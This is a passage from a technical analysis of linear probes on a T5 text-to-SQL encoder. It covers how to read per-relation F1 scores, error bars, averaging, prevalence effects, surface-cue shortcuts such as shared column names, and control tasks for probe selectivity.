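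The probe scores about 0.90 on foreign keys between columns but only 0.64 to 0.67 on foreign keys between tables, even though the two labels record the same fact about the database. If concert.singer_id points to singer.singer_id, then the concert table points to the singer table. One possible reason for the gap is the restriction on direction described in the previous section. For columns, the probe only has to rank foreign keys above primary keys. But a table can be on both ends of the relation. If a ticket table points to concert and concert points to singer, the probe has to rank ticket above concert and concert above singer.

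### What 0.63 means for "same table"

An F1 of 0.63 for two columns in the same table is only a little better than random guessing between two labels. The test had five labels for pairs of columns, and the probe did well on three of them: the two directions of a foreign key, and a column paired with itself. The other two labels, "same table" and "no relation", had 500 pairs each. A probe that labelled the first three kinds of pair perfectly and chose at random between the other two labels for the rest would get an F1 of 0.50 on both. The actual scores were 0.627 and 0.626.

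One label's F1 isn't enough to show this. A probe that labeled all 1,000 of those pairs "same table" would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.50 for that label, which gives an F1 of 0.67. That is higher than the real probe's score, even though the hypothetical probe can't distinguish the two cases at all. Its F1 for "no relation" would be zero. We can tell that the real probe has learned something because it scores above 0.50 on both labels.

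Labels that pair a column with a table follow a similar pattern. The probe recognises primary keys and the asterisk well, but its F1 scores on the labels for ordinary membership and no relation range from 0.67 to 0.75. Its main difficulty is therefore probably telling those labels apart.

### Why neighbouring words score about 0.5

Question words one position apart have the lowest scores, close to the 0.50 expected of a probe that identifies adjacent words but assigns their order at random. With 500 pairs in each order, such a probe would label 250 of each correctly, and the other 250 would be false positives for the opposite label.

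The scores for more distant words fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues cap the distance at two, so the label for an offset of two covers every pair two or more words apart. In a 13-word question, 66 pairs have this label in the forward direction, and only 11 of them are exactly two words apart. If the encoder records position only roughly, distant words should be easier for the probe to order than neighbours, and the probe does score higher on this label, at about 0.78.

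But a different kind of error would fit the real scores almost as well. A probe that always got the order right but mistook about two thirds of the neighbouring pairs for distant ones would have an F1 of 0.51 for neighbours and 0.75 for distant words. This seems less likely, because the probe trained on similar numbers of neighbouring and distant pairs and would have to make almost all its mistakes in one direction.

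Shao and Nakashole don't publish a *confusion matrix*, which counts how often the probe gave each label to pairs of each true kind. Without one, we can only infer from the F1 scores that the probe detects adjacency but not order, and that it confuses "same table" with "no relation".

### How uncertain are the scores?

In terms of the true cases the probe finds (TP), its false alarms (FP) and the cases it misses (FN), the formula for F1 becomes

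$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

When a label has few test pairs, you can sometimes recover these counts from the score. The time labels have 15 pairs each and an F1 of 0.8889 on the tuned encoder, which is possible only if the probe found 12 pairs, missed 3 and raised no false alarms. Finding one more pair would have raised the score to 0.93, and finding one fewer would have lowered it to 0.85.

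Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars are too narrow on small tests. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the result that justifies those error bars on large samples.) For F1, they recommend a Bayesian interval that initially treats every mixture of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections as equally likely. The correct rejections drop out of the calculation, which leaves a simple rule:

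$$J = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} \sim \text{Beta}(TP+1,\; FP+FN+2), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

In the first formula, *J* is the unknown true share, and the Beta distribution describes which values of *J* are plausible given the counts. For 12 hits and 3 misses, the 95% interval for F1 runs from 0.67 to 0.95, so the time relation's score of 0.889 is compatible with anything from mediocre to excellent performance.

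For labels with more support, a simpler approximation is good enough. If precision and recall are about equal, the same model gives a standard error of roughly

$$SE(F_1) \approx \sqrt{\frac{F_1(1-F_1)(2-F_1)}{2S}}$$

where *S* is the support. A 95% margin is about twice this. It comes to ±0.02 for foreign keys between columns, ±0.035 for columns in the same table, ±0.05 for cell value matches and ±0.08 for partial matches with a table name. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* uses a slightly different model, in which the support is fixed in advance and only the hits and false alarms vary. That is closer to how Shao and Nakashole sampled their pairs, but for scores like these it gives nearly the same margins.

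Both models assume that the test pairs are independent, which they aren't. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) has only 20 databases in its development set, and each one serves many questions. Databases across all of Spider average 8.8 foreign keys. If the development databases are typical, they contain about 176 foreign keys, so the 471 test pairs must include many repeats. The encoder's vectors for a repeated pair change somewhat with the question, but the names and the surrounding schema stay the same.

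In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test. If the same factor applied here, the margin would be about ±0.06 for foreign keys between columns and about ±0.11 for foreign keys between tables. The 0.25 gap between their F1 scores would still be too large to attribute to chance, but gaps of a few points between relations would mean very little.

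### Did tuning improve particular relations?

The tuned encoder scores higher than the pretrained one on 30 of the 40 labels. The average gain is 0.040 for the schema links and 0.030 for the nine difficult labels inside the schema. We can judge individual gains by combining the standard errors of the two scores. The margins below treat all pairs as independent.

| Label | Gain from tuning | 95% margin |
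|---|---|---|
| Time, word first | +0.139 | ±0.21 |
| Cell value match, word first | +0.084 | ±0.08 |
| No relation, table first and column second | +0.068 | ±0.05 |
| Partial name match, column first | +0.066 | ±0.04 |
| Foreign key between tables, forward | +0.061 | ±0.05 |
| Foreign key between columns, forward | +0.006 | ±0.03 |
| Question word paired with itself | −0.053 | ±0.02 |

The largest gain is one of the least certain because it rests on 15 pairs. The pretrained encoder's score of 0.750 could mean that the probe found 9 of them with no false positives, 12 with five, or all 15 with ten. In the first case, the two encoders would differ by just three pairs.

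About a dozen of the 40 differences exceed their margins, and most of these are gains. We would expect about two if the encoders were equally good, so tuning probably did change what the probe could decode. The table is much weaker evidence about any particular relation. After a standard correction for making 40 comparisons, the only difference that is still clear is for question words paired with themselves, where the *pretrained* encoder does better. Foreign keys between columns show no sign of a real gain.

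Both encoders faced the same test pairs, so a better comparison would take the difference between their results on each pair. Miller explains that some pairs are hard for both models, and that this method removes much of the shared variation. It would narrow the margins of error, while allowing for the repeated databases would widen them. Neither calculation is possible without the results for individual pairs.

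### Averaging F1 over many labels

There are two common ways to combine the F1 scores of many labels. The *macro average* computes F1 for each label separately and then takes the mean, so every label counts equally. The *micro average* first adds up the hits, false alarms and misses for all labels, and computes a single F1 from the totals:

$$F_{1,\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{r} F_{1,r}, \qquad F_{1,\text{micro}} = \frac{2\sum_r TP_r}{2\sum_r TP_r + \sum_r FP_r + \sum_r FN_r}$$

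*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) notes that micro F1 equals accuracy when each item has exactly one label, as it does here. This is because every mistake is both a miss for the correct label and a false alarm for the label the probe chose. Total misses therefore equal total false alarms, which makes precision, recall and accuracy equal.

The probe's micro F1 on the tuned encoder is therefore 0.811. Averaging its 40 published scores gives a macro F1 of 0.828. For the pretrained encoder, the two figures are 0.793 and 0.803.

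The macro average is usually lower than the micro average, because classifiers tend to do badly on rare labels. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 items in three classes, where a classifier gets 80 items right but finds only half of one class. Its micro F1 is 80.0% and its macro F1 is 75.7%. The relation probe's macro average is higher than its micro average because its rarest labels are schema links, on which it does well. They make up 14% of the test pairs but 35% of the labels. The two time labels have 30 pairs between them, but they affect the macro average as much as "same table" and "no relation" between columns, which have 1,000.

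The term "macro F1" is also ambiguous. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) notes that some researchers average the F1 scores, as above, while others average precision and recall first and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. The two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. Only the first can be calculated here, because Shao and Nakashole don't report precision and recall for each label.

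Even the macro average depends on the mix of relations in the test set. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains that macro averaging doesn't strictly treat all classes equally, because each label's precision depends on how common that label is. This can make a large difference for rare relations such as foreign keys.

### From a balanced test to a real schema

In Shao and Nakashole's balanced test, 19% of the column pairs are foreign keys in the forward direction. In a real schema, the share is usually far smaller. Recall needn't change as a result, because it concerns only the true foreign keys. But the probe now has many more chances to raise a false alarm for each foreign key it finds, so its precision falls. If *r* is the recall, *f* the share of other pairs that trigger a false alarm, and π the *prevalence*, meaning the share of pairs that really have the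 relation, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The following illustration is a calculation, not a measured result. Take a probe for forward foreign keys with precision and recall of 0.90 on the 14,753 test pairs, which is close to the published F1. It finds about 424 of the 471 foreign keys and raises about 47 false alarms. Now apply it to a schema with 30 columns and 5 foreign keys. There are 870 ordered pairs of different columns, and 865 of them are not forward foreign keys. The probe should find 4.5 of the 5 on average. How many false alarms it raises depends on which test pairs the original 47 were:

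| Where the 47 false alarms fell in the test | Expected false alarms in the schema | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on foreign keys in reverse order | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Evenly on all other pairs | 2.9 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Evenly on all other column pairs | 20.7 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| The same, leaving out columns paired with themselves | 27.7 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

In the second row, most of the test pairs that could produce a false alarm involve a question word or a table, so the rate for column pairs is low. In the third row, all 47 false alarms come from 1,971 column pairs, and the rate is about seven times higher. The third row seems more realistic than the second, because the probe can easily tell a column from a question word. The first row is the best case, because a schema has only as many reversed foreign keys as forward ones, so mistakes of that kind don't multiply as the schema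 grows.

The size of the effect also depends on the schema. The average Spider database has 27.6 columns and 8.8 foreign keys, so foreign keys are more common than in the example. With 28 columns and 9 foreign keys, the F1 scores in the second and third rows would be 0.83 and 0.46.

Researchers have measured drops like this with other classifiers. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) reports that a system for detecting internal ocean waves in satellite radar data had a precision of 0.794 on a balanced test and 0.192 in operation. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector had an average precision of 0.955 on two datasets where most items were positive, and 0.183 on a third where about a tenth were. The formula above predicted 0.177 for the third dataset, using the recall and prevalence measured there and a fixed false-alarm rate.

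*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) compares many measures and finds that F1 changes with prevalence even when the classifier's error rates stay the same, while *balanced accuracy* does not. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of positives the classifier finds and the share of negatives it correctly rejects. It would solve only part of the problem here, because a false-alarm rate measured on question words and tables doesn't apply to a schema's column pairs.

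Shao and Nakashole asked whether the vectors contain evidence of foreign keys. A balanced test is a reasonable way to answer that question, and none of this means that the published 0.90 is wrong. But the score doesn't show how reliably the probe would find the foreign keys in a new database.

### Accuracy and F1 for relevant columns

In the same paper, Shao and Nakashole use another classifier to test whether the tuned encoder's attention weights reveal which columns a query needs. They call a column *relevant* if it should appear in the SQL. Fewer than a tenth of columns are relevant, so this task is less balanced.

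They measured how attention from each column's first token was divided among the question, the column's own tokens, the rest of the schema and the learned prefix entries. They did this separately for each of the encoder's *heads*, the parallel attention units within each layer. In some heads, the division was very different for relevant and irrelevant columns. In one head of the last layer, an average of 73% of the attention from relevant columns went to the question, compared with 6% from irrelevant ones. In another head of that layer, 45% of the attention from irrelevant columns went to a single prefix entry, compared with 1% from relevant ones.

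Shao and Nakashole then trained a logistic regression on the attention weights that differed most clearly. They compared it with the exact-name rule from the first section and with the full model, counting a column as predicted relevant if it appeared in the model's SQL. The first row below is a trivial baseline calculated from the share of relevant columns.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
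|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "not relevant" | 0.90 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Exact name in the question | 0.940 | 0.862 | 0.463 | 0.603 |
| Logistic regression on attention weights | 0.973 | 0.867 | 0.854 | 0.860 |
| Full model | 0.984 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.915 |

All four accuracies are at least 0.90, but the F1 scores differ widely. The attention classifier and the name rule are about equally precise, but the classifier finds 85% of the relevant columns and the rule finds 46%. Exact name matching therefore can't account for the classifier's performance.

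F1 depends on which class counts as positive. If irrelevant columns counted as positive, the name rule would have an F1 of about 0.97 instead of 0.60, with the same predictions. Shao and Nakashole report F1 for the relevant columns because those are rare, which is the more demanding choice.

The attention classifier makes about 70% more mistakes than the full model, with an error rate of 2.7% instead of 1.6%. The paper describes the two as on par, since their accuracy differs by only 1.1 points. The attention weights contain much of the information about which columns the query needs, but the full model still selects columns noticeably better than a linear classifier can from those weights alone.

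## Could surface cues explain the high scores?

Shao and Nakashole compared the attention classifier with an exact-name rule but ran no such comparison for link prediction. Some of the probe's high F1 scores may therefore come from *surface cues*, which are features such as shared spelling, position or item type that predict a label even if the encoder hasn't identified the relation. The label definitions show which cues could produce the published scores, but not which ones the probe used.

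### Name matches

RAT-SQL assigns name-match labels by comparing spellings, so the surface cue fully determines the label, and any program with the same rules will reproduce the labels perfectly. The probe's scores of 0.83 to 0.95 measure how well it can recover these labels from the encoder's vectors.

The vectors don't need to contain much for that. Gan and colleagues point out that a spelling-based match score equals an average dot product of *one-hot* vectors, which have a 1 in the position for one dictionary word and zeros everywhere else. If *q* is the vector for a question word and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the vectors for the words in a name, the score is

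$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q \cdot w_i$$

For the question word "singers", *m* is 1 for a table called "singer", 1/2 for a column called "singer id", 1/3 for a table called "singer in concert" and 0 for a table called "concert". The product term in Shao and Nakashole's probe computes the same quantity when all its weights are equal. On one-hot vectors, the probe could therefore give scores of 0 to "no match", $6m - 1$ to "partial match" and $20m - 14$ to "exact match". If each match involves a single question word and names have at most five words, the right label always gets the highest score. These vectors would record only which words are present in the question and the database.

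Longer matches differ because a word's label can depend on the words next to it. If a question asks for "the singer id", the two words together equal the column's full name, and both get the exact-match label. If it asks only for "the singer", the same word is a partial match for the same column. *m* is 1/2 in both cases, so the probe can distinguish them only if the vector for "singer" also reflects the next word. Good scores on such pairs would be evidence that the encoder contributes something, but Shao and Nakashole don't report those scores separately.

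### Labels that depend mostly on one node

The "any table" relation applies whenever the column is SQL's asterisk, whatever the table. A probe only has to recognise the asterisk to score almost perfectly, and the actual score is about 0.99. It isn't clear what the probe was recognising, because the linearised schema in the first section contains no asterisk, and Shao and Nakashole don't say how they obtained a vector for it.

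Suppose a probe applied the number label whenever the question word was a number, such as "2014", and the other node was a column. It would find all 81 true pairs in each order and wrongly include the 15 pairs with a time column. If numbers rarely occurred under the other labels, its F1 would be about 0.92. The actual scores are 0.97 and 0.95, so the probe probably uses the column as well, but it could get most of its score from the number alone.

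Primary keys are a less obvious case, because the label does depend on both nodes. For example, singer_id is the primary key of the singer table only. But a probe that recognised primary keys and ignored the table would find all 465 true pairs, and it would correctly reject ordinary members of a table, since those aren't primary keys. It would be wrong only on pairs that join a primary key to some other table. If one column in five is a primary key, about 100 of the 500 unrelated pairs are of this kind, and the probe's F1 would be 0.90. The actual scores are 0.91 and 0.89. The weak scores for ordinary membership also fit this explanation, because they suggest that the probe often can't tell which table a column belongs to.

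Foreign keys between columns have the most impressive scores inside the schema, at about 0.90, but a similar shortcut would be enough to reach them. A probe could label a pair "foreign key" whenever the first column is any foreign key and the second is any primary key, without checking that they belong together. In a schema with five tables, 28 columns and nine foreign keys, each pointing to the primary key of another table, this probe would mislabel roughly 7% of column pairs within a table and 4% of unrelated column pairs. On the balanced test, it would produce about 57 false positives for 471 true pairs, giving an F1 of about 0.94.

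So a probe could match the published score without any information about which key points to which. It would still have to identify the key columns, but the text contains many clues. Many key names end in "id", and in the music database both primary keys come first in their tables. The name of the singer_id column in the concert table also includes the name of another table, which is a good sign that the column is a foreign key.

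### Shared names and identical vectors

When a node is paired with itself, its two vectors are identical in any encoder, trained or untrained. High scores on these labels are therefore no evidence that the encoder has learned anything. If anything, it's odd that the tuned encoder's scores are only 0.92 to 0.96. The form of the probe is a likely reason. Two vectors are identical when the squared distance between them is zero:

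$$\lVert e_1 - e_2 \rVert^2 = \lVert e_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert e_2 \rVert^2 - 2\, e_1 \cdot e_2 = 0$$

The probe's input contains the products needed for the last term, but not the squares needed for the other two. The dot product of two different nodes' long vectors can be larger than the dot product of a short vector with itself, so the product term alone can't always identify a node paired with itself.

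Foreign keys often have the same name as the column they point to, as singer_id does in the music database. The product term makes this repetition easy to detect. But a shared name can't show the direction of the key. Suppose the probe saw only the encoder's input embeddings, which depend on nothing but the tokens. Both singer_id columns would then have the same vector *e*, and the probe would receive the same input, $[e; e; e * e]$, for three different labels:

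- the foreign key from concert to singer
- the same key in reverse order
- either column paired with itself

A probe on the input embeddings can't distinguish a foreign key from its target when the two columns share a name, so it would have to give the same answer in both directions. If half of all foreign keys shared a name with their target, such a probe could average an F1 of at most 0.75 over the two directions, even if it made no other mistakes. The T5 probe scores about 0.90 in both directions. Unless shared names are much rarer than that in the test set, the encoder's layers must be adding something that distinguishes the two columns, such as their position or their table. This is evidence of contextual information, though that information may only mark one column as a foreign key and the other as a primary key.

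### Cell values

How hard it is to predict a cell value match depends on the parser's input. If the input includes matched values, as RASAT's does, "France" appears next to the column "country" and the encoder only has to detect a repeated word. If it doesn't, the encoder can only predict the match from general knowledge that France is a country. Nothing in the input would indicate that the database contains a concert called "Live in France".

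Shao and Nakashole don't say whether their input included cell values, and the main text of *UnifiedSKG* doesn't settle it either. On the tuned encoder, cell value matches have the lowest scores of any schema link, at 0.769 and 0.825. These scores are consistent with inferring matches from general knowledge, but an encoder that received the values and retained only rough information about them could produce similar scores. Removing any cell values from the input and running the probe again would resolve the question.

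### Two missing baselines

Two simple baselines would show how much these cues contribute. The first is a short string-matching program that labels pairs by comparing their names. It would label two columns in different tables as a foreign-key pair if their names were identical.

The other baseline is the same logistic regression trained on the encoder's input embeddings, which would show how much the probe can infer from the two names alone. The table gives the results that the label definitions suggest, because nobody has published the measurements.

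| Relation | String matching | Probe on input embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Name match | Perfect by definition | High, except where neighbouring words decide the label |
| "Any table" | Perfect | Near perfect if the asterisk has its own embedding |
| Number | High, with a rule for digits | High |
| Column paired with itself | Confuses it with a repeated name | Confuses it with a repeated name |
| Primary key | Moderate, from names that end in "id" | Moderate to high, from typical key names |
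| Foreign key between columns | Finds shared names but not direction | Finds shared names but not their direction |
| Cell value match | Good only if the input includes the values | Partial, from associations such as France and "country" |

Even with a high baseline, the probe's result would show that the T5 encoder contains information from which the probe can predict the relation. But if the input embeddings gave nearly the same F1, the result would show that the encoder preserves the names and would provide little evidence about whether it computes how they relate.

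### What happens when researchers remove the cues?

In other probing experiments, researchers have tested for surface cues by removing test items that can be answered from a cue, changing the words, and subtracting the cue from the vectors.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, dropped items that a probe could solve by memorisation. They examined 17 datasets for ten language tasks, including parts of speech, names and grammatical relations. In each, they counted the test items that also appear in the training data, always with the same label, which a probe can get right by remembering the words, whatever the encoder adds. The share of such items ranged from 3% in a dataset of relations between nouns to 98% in one of the part-of-speech datasets.

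They then tested BERT and RoBERTa, another pretrained language model, against copies with random weights. On one part-of-speech dataset, dropping the memorisable items cut a linear probe's accuracy by 16% on trained BERT, to 79.7%, and by 59% on random BERT, to 25.9%. Random encoders lost a larger share of their accuracy on 11 of the 17 datasets. Memorisation had inflated the random encoders' scores and so hidden part of the trained encoders' advantage.

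The results were mixed for relations between two words. The table shows accuracy on the remaining items for two tasks from the same collection of English web text.

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the grammatical relation | Linear | 69.4% | 32.6% |
| Name the grammatical relation | One hidden layer | 80.6% | 42.4% |
| Decide whether two words are related | Linear | 66.5% | 62.7% |
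| Decide whether two words are related | One hidden layer | 79.3% | 72.7% |

BERT may still have the information despite the small gap on the second task. Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the vectors of the two words before giving them to the probe. A linear probe on that average can't express a match between the words because it has no product term.

Spider keeps its training and test databases separate, but names such as "name" and "id" recur in many of them. The question word "name" paired with a column called "name" is always at least a partial match, and a probe can memorise this. An easy check would be to drop all test pairs whose two names appear together in the training pairs with only one label, and see which F1 scores stay high.

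Changing the words is a stricter test. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) asked whether probes for grammar rely on the meanings of words. They trained probes on ordinary English sentences, then tested them on sentences with the same structure but with words replaced by invented ones that looked English and had the same grammatical form. A probe that relies only on grammar should do equally well on both versions.

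On all three models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2), both probes did worse on the nonsense sentences. One probe, scored by the share of grammatical links it recovered, lost an average of 15.4 percentage points, but its score on BERT stayed 20.4 points above a baseline that combined context-free word vectors with word positions. The structural probe fared worse. Its lead on BERT over a baseline that ignored the words entirely fell by 53%, and on GPT-2 the probe did slightly worse than linking every word to its neighbour.

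Hall Maudslay and Cotterell warn that the fault may lie with the probes rather than the language models, because the probes had trained only on normal sentences. They would have preferred to train the probes on nonsense as well, but they didn't have enough invented words. A language model may also process unfamiliar strings badly in general, which would lower the score even if the probe used no information about meaning. Their experiment shows that the original scores combined grammar with other cues, but not how much grammar the models encode.

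For each language model, they also trained probes on the input embeddings, which reflect a word and its position but not the rest of the sentence. The T5 probe lacks this baseline.

### When the cue and the label always coincide

Subtracting a cue from the vectors can go wrong if the cue matches the label too closely. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, studied a probe that seemed to detect which kind of reasoning a model was using. They gave 750 problems from three benchmarks to the language model Qwen3-14B, and labelled each problem deductive, inductive or abductive (inferring the best explanation) according to its benchmark. A logistic regression on the layer-32 vectors predicted the label with 100% accuracy.

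But the probe could just as well have been recognising the benchmark. The three benchmarks differ in vocabulary, subject and layout, and one offers two answer choices where the others offer four. A probe trained to predict the benchmark also scored 100%, which was inevitable because the two sets of labels group the problems identically.

To find out which explanation was right, Sahoo and colleagues used a regression to predict each vector from the response length, the number of answer options and the benchmark. They subtracted the prediction and retrained the probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the chance level of one third, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

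That conclusion doesn't follow. To see why, consider the benchmark alone and ignore the slight shrinkage in their regression method. The prediction for each problem is then the average vector of its benchmark, so the remainder is

$$r_i = h_i - \bar{h}_{\text{benchmark}(i)}$$

After this subtraction, the remaining vectors from each benchmark average zero. A logistic regression can separate groups only by weighted sums of the numbers in their vectors. When all the groups have the same average, its best fit to the training data ignores the vectors. Since each benchmark has its own reasoning label, the subtraction also removes any average difference between kinds of reasoning. Accuracy would therefore fall to chance even if the model reasoned in three distinct ways and the probe had detected them.

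Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove genuine signal. They suggest subtracting only the number of options and the response length, but leave this to future work. Their other evidence is more informative but limited. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and it matched the intended kind 42.5% of the time, not far above chance. They also added a vector to the model's internal state to push it from one kind of reasoning towards another. This corrected 40.0% of wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random vectors, but the test used at most 15 problems and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

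The experiment shows that 100% accuracy is no evidence for reasoning modes when the benchmark explains it equally well. But to decide between these explanations, researchers need problems in which the benchmark and the kind of reasoning vary independently.

Name-match labels have the same problem, because spelling determines them completely. Removing all information about shared spelling from the T5 vectors would leave the probe unable to predict these labels, whatever else the vectors encode. Foreign keys are easier to study, because some have different names from the columns they reference and some unrelated columns share a name. If name similarity were removed, any signal of the foreign-key relation itself would remain.

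### Links between words with different spellings

There is evidence that pretrained language models can link a question to a schema without shared spelling. *Proton*, by Wang and colleagues, looks for links without training a classifier. It runs the question and schema through a pretrained model once and records the vector $h_j$ for each schema item. Then it hides one question word *i* behind a mask, runs the model again and measures how far each schema item's vector has moved:

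$$f(q_i, s_j) = d\big(h_{j \setminus i},\; h_j\big)$$

If hiding "artist" greatly changes the vector for the singer table, the method treats the two as related. It rescales the distances to between 0 and 1 and keeps the links above a chosen threshold. The method isn't trained on RAT-SQL's labels, so it can't simply have learned the name-matching rule from them.

Wang and colleagues give several examples where the method found a correct link that string matching missed. It linked "students" to a table called "highschooler", "republics" to a column for the form of government, "French" to the column "Citizenship", and "accepted" to the column "decision". It also avoided falsely linking the word "average", in a question about the average capacity of stadiums, to a column called "average" in the stadium table.

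These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't score the links against a full set of human labels. It does report how parsers performed when given the new links in addition to the usual ones. The comparison includes Spider-Syn, a version of Spider's development questions in which people replaced words from the schema with synonyms. The first parser below is RAT-SQL with Grappa, a language model pretrained on table data, and the other two are versions of LGESQL, a related graph-based parser.

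| Parser | Spider, without and with new links | Spider-Syn, without and with new links |
|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL with Grappa | 71.2% → 73.1% | 49.1% → 62.6% |
| LGESQL with RoBERTa | 71.7% → 73.3% | 54.1% → 58.6% |
| LGESQL with ELECTRA | 75.3% → 76.3% | 64.6% → 65.6% |

For the first two parsers, the gain is much larger on synonyms, where string matching fails, as we would expect if the method finds links based on meaning. The strongest parser gains only one point on either set, perhaps because it already extracts most of these links itself. The method is limited as a probe because a large change in a vector shows that the model's representation of a column depends on a question word, but not how the two are related.

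Gan and colleagues removed the exact-match links from parsers. With BERT as the encoder, this had almost no effect on ordinary Spider questions but helped when the spelling changed. They also tested schemas with typing errors, made by adding a random letter to every schema word of more than five letters.

| RAT-SQL with BERT | Spider | Spider-Syn | Extra letter inside the word | Extra letter at the end |
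|---|---|---|---|---|
| With exact-match links | 69.7% | 48.2% | 30.9% | 54.8% |
| Without them | 69.3% | 52.7% | 32.3% | 66.2% |
| Trained on synonyms, with links | 68.1% | 58.0% | 33.6% | 58.1% |
| Trained on synonyms, without links | 69.7% | 60.4% | 38.1% | 66.4% |

A parser that gets 52.7% of synonym questions right without any exact-match links must be connecting many differently spelled words by meaning. Shared spelling still helps a good deal, since the same parser gets 69.3% of the original questions right. The results on typing errors suggest that shared spelling helps through familiar tokens. Accuracy hardly falls when a word has an extra letter at the end, because BERT's tokenizer can often split it into the correct word and a leftover piece. An extra letter inside the word usually prevents this split, and accuracy then drops by more than half.

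Neither study tested T5, and both measured the parser's queries rather than what a linear probe can decode. They make it plausible that T5's encoder also contains links based on meaning, but they don't show that Shao and Nakashole's probe found such links, since the probe could score well using name matches alone.

### A test set that would separate the explanations

A better test would use pairs for which the surface cue and the true relation predict different labels. The music database can provide examples of each kind:

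| Change | Pair to test | Label from shared spelling | True relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question says "artist" instead of "singer" | "artist" and table singer | No link | Link |
| None | "name" and concert.name | Link | No link, since the person wants the singer's name |
| concert.singer_id becomes concert.performer | concert.performer and singer.singer_id | No relation | Foreign key |
| None | singer.name and concert.name | Foreign key | No relation |

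Spider-Syn already provides many questions for the first row. The new column names should be ordinary words, because the results for typing errors show how badly an encoder can handle unfamiliar strings. They should also give a human reader a fair chance of recognising the key. If concert.singer_id became concert.x7, nobody could infer the relation from the text, so we could learn nothing from a failure.

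Renaming might also lower the score simply because it changes the schema. One control is to rename *both* singer_id columns to performer_id, which changes the words but preserves the match. If F1 stayed high when both columns were renamed but fell when only one was, the probe would be relying on the shared name.

This test should also include the input-embedding baseline. The embeddings for "artist" and "singer" are probably similar, so a probe could link them without using context. The word "name" is harder to link correctly because singer.name and concert.name have the same input embedding, so a probe on those embeddings must treat "name" the same way when paired with either column. If a probe on the final vectors linked "name" to singer.name but not to concert.name, the difference could only come from the encoder's layers.

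But the existing probe could fail this test even if the encoder contains the right information. In its training labels, "artist" has no link to the singer table and "name" matches both columns, so a probe that learned those labels well would miss links based on meaning. To test whether such links are decodable, researchers would need to train a second probe on human labels, such as the schema links that Lei and colleagues had students correct by hand, and compare both probes on the same pairs. If only the second probe succeeded, the encoder would contain links based on meaning that the original F1 scores did not measure.

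## Did the probe learn the relation itself?

A probe is trained, so it may learn to work out a relation that the encoder never worked out. Hewitt and Liang warn that powerful probes can do this. In an extreme case, the encoder's vectors could simply list the words in the question and schema, and the probe could be a complete schema linker. The probe would get a high F1, but the score would show only that the encoder had kept the words.

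### A whole decoder as a probe

The name-reconstruction test in Shao and Nakashole's paper comes close to this extreme, because its probe is a full T5-large decoder, which has more than half of the model's parameters. The probe recovered 96.5% of names from the tuned encoder, but also 49.2% from the random-weight one.

The random encoder was untrained, but its weights still turn different tokens into different vectors, so the decoder can learn which vector stands for which token. It recovered about half of the column names this way. The 96.5% is therefore good evidence that the tuned encoder's output preserves the names, but only part of that score can be credited to what the encoder learned.

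The 49.2% also depends on the decoder's starting weights, and the paper's main text and appendix differ on what these were. According to the appendix, the decoder started from pretrained weights. This is probably right, because the learning rate listed there, 0.00001, is low and suits a model that needs only small adjustments. A pretrained decoder has already learned which tokens tend to follow each other, so if it can read "singer" and an underscore, it can guess "id". Some of the 49.2% may come from such guesses.

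If Shao and Nakashole had used this decoder for link prediction, a high score would be very hard to interpret. The link probes are at least about two thousand times smaller, so they can contribute much less to a score. Researchers usually measure how much with a control task.

### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. Their simplest example is part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, using 45 tags. The control version goes like this:

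1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. Give each word a random tag, drawn in the same proportions as the real tags. The word "singer" might become a preposition.
3. Use that tag for every occurrence of the word, in training and in testing, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the random tags.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

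No encoder can have learned these tags in advance, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. If it succeeds, it could have memorised much of the real task too.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edges, where the probe has to identify the word that each word depends on grammatically. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. They trained all the probes on vectors from the first contextual layer of ELMo.

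| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

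(The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its table shows that this figure belongs to a version trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input during training.)

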